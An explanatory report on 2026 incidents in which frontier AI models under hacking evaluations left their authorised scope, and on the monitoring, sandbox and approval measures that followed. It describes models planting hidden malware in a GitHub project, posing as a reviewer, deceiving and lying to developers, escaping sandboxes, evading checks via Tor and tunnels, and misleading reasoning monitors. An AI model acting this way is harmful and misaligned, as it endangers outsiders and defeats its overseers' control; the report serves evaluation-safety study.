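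Irregular accepted that a human oversight had caused the clash of names. It maintains that the whole issue came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's description fits the Opus 4.7 runs and the OpenAI case, where a model attacked a site with the fictional target's name, but not the Python package incident.

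The firm also sees nothing particularly notable in how the models behaved, since the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. Lahav has been less consistent. In August, he told The Indian Express that the models had compounded his company's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. In November, Bloomberg reports, he blamed the configuration and said the repair was "actually very straightforward" and had taken less than a day. An engineer could therefore also have found the fault before the tests started.

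Constantin sees one misconfigured environment as a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four companies losing control of four models would have been evidence of what the models can do. Anthropic's own second review makes the two issues hard to separate.

### Anthropic's second assessment

In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in its later assessment. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

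The main evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers changed what the model had seen at some point in a transcript and ran the model again from there. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

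Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A written statement of scope might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the July incidents, but relying on one for Mythos 5 would be unwise. The encouraging part of the July report was that the internal research model had stopped its attack, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

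Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be quite different.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led them to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. It now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without hacking safeguards.

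### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms would allow METR to ask who approved each session and what that person had seen, which the outside review of OpenAI's breach could not cover.

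METR appears to have published no findings from this investigation by early November 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is a separate piece of work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

A reviewer's independence depends partly on access and partly on control over publication. Reviewers had little formal independence in an earlier METR engagement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal document, and Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for outside evaluators.

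### Why outside testers need deep access

After such incidents, developers might give outsiders only the public version of a model, with all its protections on. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testers would then have to get past the filters and would face limits on the number of requests, which can leave them with too few results to draw conclusions. They add that testing after release comes too late to affect the decision to release.

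They sort access into three levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access. The tester sends requests and reads the replies, with little information about how the developer built the model.
- **AL2** is grey-box access. The tester can also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and can train the model further on chosen examples.
- **AL3** is white-box access. The tester can inspect and change the model's internal workings, and receives comprehensive documentation.

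Each step can uncover things that the one before it misses. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, so someone who only reads replies may miss a dangerous ability that further training can bring out. The model's word probabilities give a steadier estimate of performance from fewer attempts. Outsiders also bring methods that the developer's staff lack, and make it harder for a developer to report only its favourable results.

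Testing a model without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI removed for hacking tests does not require deep access on this scale. Charnock and colleagues place models without filters, and even those without training to refuse harmful requests, under black-box access. This suits the scale's purpose, which is to measure how much a tester can learn about a model and how much a leak would harm its developer. But a model tested at the lowest level of access can still do great damage if its test machine is connected to the internet.

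The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external testers of two earlier Claude models had one week. They object to short periods because testers cannot adapt their methods or repeat failed runs. A period as short as Irregular's two or three days may also leave less time to check the network.

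### The RUSI framework

The most detailed proposal for securing such access came out in May 2026, before anyone knew of the incidents. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, with support from Google. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and civil society.

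The Access–Risk Matrix is a table with kinds of access down the side and kinds of harm across the top. The access ranges from sending requests to changing a model's internals or using the computers it runs on. The harms include theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities by a rival, tampering, bypassed safety controls, accidental exposure of information, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The last category, weaponisation, covers an adversary who uses the model to cause harm. A cell is high risk if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. For example, read access to a model's internals is high risk for theft, and write access is high risk for tampering.

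Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. Passwords should expire automatically, testers should receive only the access they need, and sessions should be logged and the logs reviewed. Contracts should require testers to report incidents, and developers should assess a tester's security before granting access. The developer alone is responsible for all the technical controls. Responsibility for nearly all the others is shared, and the tester is solely responsible for none.

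These measures deal mainly with theft and leakage. Hurel and colleagues recognise "model misbehaviour" as a separate source of risk and warn that it can combine with operational failures, which fairly describes what happened at Irregular. But they concentrate on people who steal or misuse a model and on accidents that expose it. In the row of their matrix that includes network access, they rate the danger that outside content might mislead the model and that attackers might keep a way in, but not the danger that the model might attack someone else.

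The proposed requirement to report incidents could still have alerted Google and Meta sooner if anyone had noticed the intrusions, and the proposed security assessment might have exposed weak checks at Irregular. But an assessment made when a company first receives access cannot establish whether a particular network is closed on the day of a test, and none of the proposed controls requires anyone to confirm that. The joint responsibilities also do not specify who decides when the two sides disagree or when, as here, each believes that the network is sealed.

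The matrix could cover this hazard with one more column, for harm that the model under test does to outsiders. Its ratings would differ considerably from those for theft. Permission to read the model's internals would score low, because reading them gives the model no new way to act. An internet connection would score high even if the tester had only the most limited access to the model.

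## UK AISI's tests with internet access switched on

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Irregular had left its connection open by mistake. The institute tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with live internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some against real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

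### Why AISI wanted a live connection

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network that mimics real systems, with one it already had. Seven models worked on capture-the-flag tasks in the two ranges. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of them. The agents could reach the internet without breaking out.

AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and match a human attacker's resources. The first aim requires less access than the second. Agents that only need tools can use a fixed set of downloads, or a gateway that connects to a short list of approved sites. An agent standing in for a human attacker might also need to open accounts or rent servers, which brings it into contact with outsiders. AISI's incident post has no figure for how much open access raised the agents'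 scores. Running the same model on the same range with and without the connection would measure this, and anyone deciding whether to allow live access should want to see the result first.

AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Open internet access was standard only in its hacking tests, where an agent could do a lot of damage with it.

### Who approved the runs, and on what evidence

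In its public post on the incident, AISI does not name anyone who authorised the session, describe a step that required authorisation, or say who had earlier judged open access an acceptable risk. Because internet access was the default, nobody may have decided in July whether these particular models should have it. AISI now requires someone to justify internet access each time, and Anthropic has adopted a similar case-by-case rule.

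Besides the team running the evaluation, AISI had a security team that could have made a second check. AISI does not say in its post whether the security team saw the plan beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have set conditions, because they let AISI switch off their filters as a trusted tester. AISI does not say whether either company knew that the range had an open connection. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" modelled on the records of software changes. The receipt would settle these questions by showing what ran, in what configuration and who approved it.

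On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. AISI's agents had an easier route to the internet than OpenAI's, so the announcement was a good reason for an approver to reconsider leaving access switched on.

The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had not thought that models with safety training clearly needed such instructions. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

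### What the agents did

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent failed to get into the simulated network and turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent targeted two unconnected developers because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet names. A name clash had similarly misled models in Irregular's tests. The agent submitted an apparent bug fix containing hidden malware, used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and sent the developers deceptive emails. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accident.

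In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login details so that other agents on the same task could use them.

Both of Sol's actions happened in one run. Sol opened accounts with six providers of internet-naming and tunnelling services, which can make a private machine reachable from outside, and got past four checks meant to block bots. It then put a malicious server online to attack a machine on the simulated range. The target was within scope, but Sol had used outside services that the test did not permit. In four runs, Mythos 5 also used tunnelling services to expose attack tools. The total of 19 therefore covers very different degrees of harm, and a plan that limits "out-of-scope actions" would need to define them before the evaluation starts.

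AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither had agreed to take part, unlike banks that consent in advance to attacks on their live systems.

### The alert and the restart

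On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

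AISI used its authority to stop a test much better than OpenAI did on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let their test continue. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI might have missed it for longer if the agent had not used Tor. Someone reading each day's transcripts before allowing the next day's runs might have found it sooner.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security, supported the work, which also covered how AISI makes decisions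 about risk.

A pause of about two months, with public conditions, is much closer to a real gate than OpenAI's repair in early July. But AISI set the conditions itself and announced that it had met them. The security centre has no obvious stake in AISI's test schedule, but its support for the work doesn't amount to the power to refuse a restart. In August, AISI also planned an independent review by METR, though the two organisations had not yet settled its scope.

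### How large a pilot would have been enough

A pilot might have revealed the problem before the full session. AISI's overall rate was 10 in 122, or 8.2%. If every run had that same chance of going out of scope, and no run affected another, the chance that a pilot of 20 runs would show nothing is:

(1 − 0.082)^20 ≈ 0.18

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.082) ≈ 35

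Both assumptions are doubtful. The 8.2% is a single rate pooled over seven models that behaved very differently. One of the 10 runs was Sol's, which leaves nine for Mythos 5, and Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports the same count from Anthropic. Separate calculations for the two models give very different pilot sizes:

| Models | Runs out of scope | Rate | Chance that 20 runs show nothing | Runs for about a 95% chance of seeing one case |
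|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 18% | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 1% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 56% | 103 |

The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their combined runs. Even if all five had the same rate of going out of scope, this would rule out only rates above about 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

The mix of models in the pilot also matters. If its 35 runs were divided equally among the seven models, each would get five. If the rates in the table are right and the other five models never leave scope, the chance that no run leaves scope is 0.791^5 × 0.971^5, or about 27%, rather than the 5% from the pooled calculation. A pilot should therefore be large enough for each model separately. Sol alone would have needed nearly as many runs as AISI's whole exercise.

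The runs were not independent either, because agents reused material from earlier runs. Wiping the test machines between runs would not have prevented this, because some of the material was on GitHub. If, for illustration, only five of the 10 runs would have gone out of scope without this material, the underlying rate would be 4.1% and a pilot would need about 72 runs. A pilot can also look safer than the session that follows it, because its first agents have no earlier material to reuse.

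A more basic drawback of a live pilot is that it would risk the same harm it was meant to help prevent. At AISI's overall rate, about three of 35 runs on the open internet would go out of scope, and any of these might involve a stranger.

### GPT-6 Astra in full simulation

AISI later tested for the same kind of behaviour in a fully simulated environment, so nobody was exposed to it. On 28 September, it reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the hacking filters off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the victim will later install. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%, although nobody had asked for one.

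At an attack rate of 29.2%, nine independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. A session as large as July's would produce about 36 attacks, so an approver with this result would have had strong grounds to refuse Astra an open internet connection.

Sol is the only model here with both a live and a simulated figure, but they measure different things. The live figure, one run in 35, covers any unsanctioned action, while the simulated figure covers only completed supply-chain attacks. Even if they measured the same thing, a true rate of 6.3% would produce at most one case in 35 runs about a third of the time. Sol's results are therefore too sparse to show whether models behave differently in simulation.

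OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models the other way round, with Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never doing so, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better at staying within its authorised scope and refers to a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Socket notes that the same documentation includes outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, and that OpenAI left these tests out of its launch announcement.

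These results can all be correct, because some tasks give a model more reason to attack than others, and completing an attack depends on a model's skill as well as its tendency to try. Sol may have started attacks that it could not finish, so it would be useful to report the rate of attempted attacks as well as completed ones. An approver needs results from a simulation that closely resembles the planned session, so Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test would have been poor evidence for giving it live access on AISI's range.

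### Whether simulated results should come first

Simulation lets testers run large pilots without endangering outsiders. It also lets them use resampling, which AISI and Anthropic both used to study what Mythos 5 had done in July.

The main objection is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is in a simulation. If it thinks someone is assessing it, it may behave unusually well, and a clean result would be falsely reassuring. It may also attack more freely than it would on the live internet if it thinks no real person can be harmed, which would lead testers to overestimate the danger.

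AISI's later experiments suggest that a belief that it was in a simulation does little to excuse Mythos 5's behaviour. In simulated copies of the original test, researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

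Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But their own experiments were simulated, so Mythos 5 may have taken the added warnings as part of the exercise.

Anthropic made a slightly different change and got a different result. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns from a chosen point in the original transcript. The figure fell to 13% when researchers added observations about the risk to real people to the model's earlier reasoning, Radar Digital reports. The model may be influenced more by reasoning that appears to be its own than by facts in a summary. Timing may also matter. Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 abandoned it in only 2% of cases, or 5% when given further information that its targets were real. Reminding the model later did very little, which is a good reason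 to have a monitor that blocks the first step.

Anthropic got the 83% by starting from a point in an unusually bad transcript, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of an attack in a fresh run. Only nine of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs went out of scope at all.

Newer models did better in Anthropic's reruns. Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began attacks in 0% to 13% of cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

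Approvers should therefore require simulated results before granting live access, but use them only as a reason to refuse or restrict it. A high rate of attacks is enough to rule out an open connection, even if the model claims that it was playing along. The approver still has to ask how much harm the connection would allow if the rate is low, because the model might behave differently on a real network. AISI (2026) now similarly holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

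Some setups fall between a sealed range and the open internet. Three American agencies issued voluntary guidance on 16 October that recommends a strict list of permitted connections and a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also advise organisations to start or resume an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. For training, OpenAI now uses stored copies of web pages that its models can search without a live connection, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

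Stored pages would give an agent much of the information it needs, and testers could supply approved tools in the same way. But stored pages cannot replace the people who answer emails or review code changes. To find out whether a model will deceive a software maintainer, testers would also have to simulate the maintainer convincingly enough that the model does not dismiss the exchange as a test.

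## Anthropic's conditions for resuming evaluations

Anthropic ended its July halt in stages. It restarted its own hacking tests after a short pause, while outside organisations that test its unreleased models waited longer. Both kinds of test were running again by 31 August, when Anthropic published the conditions for them. The company had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said these pauses gave it time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

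Anthropic does not say who approved the restarts. Whoever approved them could examine the repairs but had only a preliminary explanation of what had gone wrong. METR's independent review was still being planned in August, and Anthropic published its fuller explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The approver had some evidence about Anthropic's own sandboxes. During the pause, the company ran automated monitors over recent transcripts and found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox to reach something it was not supposed to reach. It did find several configuration faults that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing these faults when it announced that the tests were running again, so it had accepted them as residual risk, whether or not anyone recorded the decision.

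### The six conditions

The conditions apply to any organisation that uses its own software to run hacking tests on unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says it follows them too.

| Condition | Failure it answers | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation | Irregular's test machines had an open connection that nobody knew about | The organisation running the environment |
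| The model probes the sandbox under close supervision | OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws | The same organisation |
| Confirmation that each task is solvable | Models that were stuck looked for other targets | The same organisation |
| Scope stated in every prompt, as instructions | Prompts denied that there was internet access and did not list what was in scope | Whoever writes the prompt, which was Anthropic in its own July cases |
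| A live monitor that ends a run | Nobody noticed the incidents as they happened | The organisation running the environment |
| A separate decision on any test that needs the internet | AISI's agents acted against strangers over an open connection | Anthropic and the outside tester together |

### A sealed network and a task that stays solvable

By default, the sandbox should allow one outside connection, to the interface the test software uses to reach the model. The access keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox.

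The check for internet access has to cover every machine that the model could control by the end of the run. In the July incidents, Mythos 5 reached the internet with login details that it found during its task. The internal research model went out through the machines it had been told to attack, which were connected, and the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. A tester who only tried to open a website from the machine where the model started might have concluded that the network was sealed.

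The environment can also change after the check. The internal research model was partway through its task when the environment automatically shut down its target after a 24-hour limit. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet. The early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Both tasks may have been solvable at the start, in which case a working solution on file would not have prevented either incident.

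Telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible might have helped more, but Anthropic did not make this a condition. Anthropic tested the instruction by rerunning the internal research model from points in its original transcript. The model gave up within four turns every time when restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. In the real Opus 4.6 incident, the command to abort failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and the model tried seven more times.

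### Instructions that fade and monitors that can be misled

Anthropic wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if the network turns out to be open, as it did in July.

Anthropic's reruns suggest such instructions can work, at least for some models. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69% of reruns from one point in its transcript. When researchers added a banner to the site saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

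Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope also helped, but less so the earlier the reminder came. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% when one turn came in between, and 40% when three did. These reminders came after the model had already started on a harmful course, so the effect of a clear scope in the opening prompt might last longer. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its incident. Although the conditions do not require it, a tester would be wise to repeat the limits throughout a run that long.

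The monitor must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must be given the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's internal version blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers need only a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise after a run has violated its scope, so the first harmful action may already have happened.

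The filters on Anthropic's public models cannot serve this purpose because they flag the exercise itself. When Anthropic tried them on the incident transcripts, the instructions triggered them almost immediately. Even when given only the model's actions, the filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript.

Mythos 5's references to a simulation misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the monitor's input, it flagged about half. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model wrote about the harm it was doing, and it flagged nothing when it was given only the actions. Two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without, would have caught both incidents.

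Anthropic built its new live monitors after these incidents and gives no figure for how reliably they catch the behaviour involved. The conditions do not require testers to try out their own monitors, which a tester could do by planting a violation and seeing whether the run ends.

### Tests that need the internet

Some tests lose much of their value without a live connection. For these, Anthropic works with the outside tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is the only one of the six conditions that gives Anthropic a part in deciding on a particular test, and the standard is sensible. Anthropic does not say how often a monitor may fail and still count as reliable, or who decides if the two sides disagree.

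In October, Anthropic adopted a stricter rule for itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases of models misusing real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. When a scientific tool on a university's website gave an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the tool and used it to run commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form it had been told not to submit, and another run sent the police a tip containing invented information, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

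Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and reports that they had minimal effects. But the August conditions covered only hacking tests, and these cases showed that a model can misuse a live connection during more ordinary work. The company has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has also moved some public tests offline and dropped others.

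Anthropic's blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases in testing. This is a useful minimum, but the company already knew about those cases, and an approver needs to know how well the tools work on behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### Who certifies that a partner has complied

Anthropic's published text does not require anyone to certify that the conditions have been met. Anthropic has asked outside testers to commit to the practices, but it says only that they "should" take most of the individual steps. It uses weaker wording for others, such as a second sandbox around the first and a long period of probing before the evaluation begins, which testers would "ideally" have.

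ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the commitment as a requirement, and in September Anthropic wrote of requirements that partners "must meet". The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is to assume that a tester must make the promise to get the model, but nobody outside the testing organisation has to confirm that it kept the promise on a given day. The conditions do not mention a report to Anthropic before the first run or a penalty for skipping a step.

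This leaves much of the July problem unsolved, because with only a general commitment to check the network, neither Anthropic nor Irregular would have known whether the other had checked it. Anthropic could wait to provide the model until it receives a dated test of the network, the transcripts of the sandbox probe and a solution to each task.

No independent party certifies the conditions either. AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testing the model is separate from checking an outside tester's sandbox. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR has also had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems since October.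 That access may let METR see how Anthropic approves its own tests, but it would not let METR see inside a contractor's network or refuse the start of a test.

The conditions also don't cover certain partners to whom Anthropic gives the same model, Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, for purposes other than evaluation. In August, Anthropic was still writing companion practices for these partners.

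### A test with no permitted solution

Anthropic added a deliberately broken capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests. The task runs on a simulated internet, and an automated auditor simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counts a run as severely harmful if the model does something such as fake an identity, plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into someone else's system.

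Mythos 5 had far more such runs than the newer models. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error on Opus 5's 31% and Mythos 5.1's 33% is about seven percentage points, so the test results can't be used to rank the two. Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%.

This gives approvers a measure, missing in July, of what a model does when the solvability condition fails. The condition will sometimes fail, because a target can break during a run. An approver who saw Mythos 5's rate of 82% would have good reason to insist on a sealed network before authorising a session with it, whatever the prompt said.

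A low score is much harder to use as evidence. Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in only 22% of runs, yet it had attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same evaluation. Anthropic also warns that the absolute rates may be too high, because the auditor is trying to provoke the model. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

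Anthropic does not name a score that would prevent a session from starting, so approvers can consider the result, but no result automatically blocks a session.

### What a clean sandbox probe proves

During the supervised probe, the model has instructions to stop and report if it escapes. An escape is very informative because it reveals a fixable flaw. A probe in which nothing happens is harder for an approver to judge.

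Suppose that the model escapes in a fraction p of trials and that the trials do not affect one another. The chance of seeing no escape in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the escape rate is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a session of 5,000 runs would produce about 50 escapes.

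An approver might want the chance of even one escape in those 5,000 runs to be below 5%. That requires a far lower rate:

1 − (1 − p)^5,000 < 0.05, so p < 0.0513 / 5,000, or about 1 in 100,000

Showing this by trials alone would take about 290,000 trials without an escape. A session of any size would need about 58 escape-free trials for each planned run.

| Clean trials | Highest escape rate they leave open | Chance of at least one escape in 5,000 runs at that rate |
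|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| 290,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

Running 290,000 supervised trials before each session would be impractical. If each trial took a supervisor an hour, supervising them all would occupy about 160 people for a year. An hour is also short compared with the runs in the incidents, which lasted at least ten hours.

The bound is a worst case. A sandbox with no flaws has an escape rate of zero, and 300 clean trials are what anyone would expect to see from it. They would also be fairly likely from a sandbox with a flaw that the model finds once in a thousand attempts:

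0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

The trials probably provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. If the first copy overlooks a weakness, many of the others may too.

In another respect the probe is harsher than the session, because the model is told to escape, while in an ordinary run it may never try. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. If the model tried to escape in 3.1% of the session's runs and succeeded in 1% of those attempts, the overall escape rate would be 0.031%, and the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 runs would be about 79%. The real figure could be lower, since most tasks in a well-prepared session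 have a permitted solution.

### Several barriers and the power to stop

Anthropic acknowledges that before July it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Adding layers greatly reduces the number of trials an approver needs.

Suppose that 300 probes of the sandbox are clean. The testers then place the model outside the sandbox on purpose, 100 times, and a second barrier keeps it off the internet each time. Finally, they plant 100 violations, and the monitor stops every one before it can do harm. By the same 3/n rule, the second barrier and the monitor could each still fail up to 3% of the time. If the three protections fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in one run is at most:

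0.01 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000009, or about 1 in 110,000

This reaches the target with 500 trials instead of 290,000, although the confidence that all three limits hold at once is only about 86%.

The calculation is valid only if the protections fail for unrelated reasons, and the incidents give reasons to doubt that they do. Mythos 5's reasoning misled both the model and the monitor that read it. At OpenAI, an agent used the package service's own internet connection to get around the network controls that had stopped it elsewhere. Before multiplying the figures, an approver should look for anything that could defeat two layers together. Testers should also try each layer with the previous one already breached, because there is otherwise no evidence of how it performs against an escaped model.

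The authority to stop a whole session limits the harm when the layers fail. A monitor that ends only one run leaves the others going with access to the same flaw. At an escape rate of 1%, all 5,000 runs would eventually produce about 50 escapes. If testers ran 50 at a time and halted the session at the first escape, the other 49 runs in progress would produce about another half an escape on average. Testers can do this only if someone on watch may halt the whole session without asking permission. Anthropic's conditions require the monitor to alert a person but do not specify what that person may do.

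All of these figures also apply only to one model in one sandbox. In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 went outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline is encouraging, but it only shows how often a model goes outside, and a newer model may also be better at finding a way out. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for security flaws. Three hundred failed escapes by Mythos 5.1 would therefore be little evidence that a sandbox could hold Mythos 5.2.

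Even for one model, the rate depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary in an earlier set of simulated programming tasks, which Anthropic reported in September, but it went outside the weakened sandbox in about a fifth of the scenarios. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and its public version, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The approver should require new trials after any change to the model, the sandbox or the type of task.

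### The training freeze of April 2026

Months before anyone discovered the incidents, Anthropic had already introduced a formal certification requirement for part of its work, in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each task has an environment, which includes the software the model works in and a way of scoring what it does. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

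By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could fix them. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

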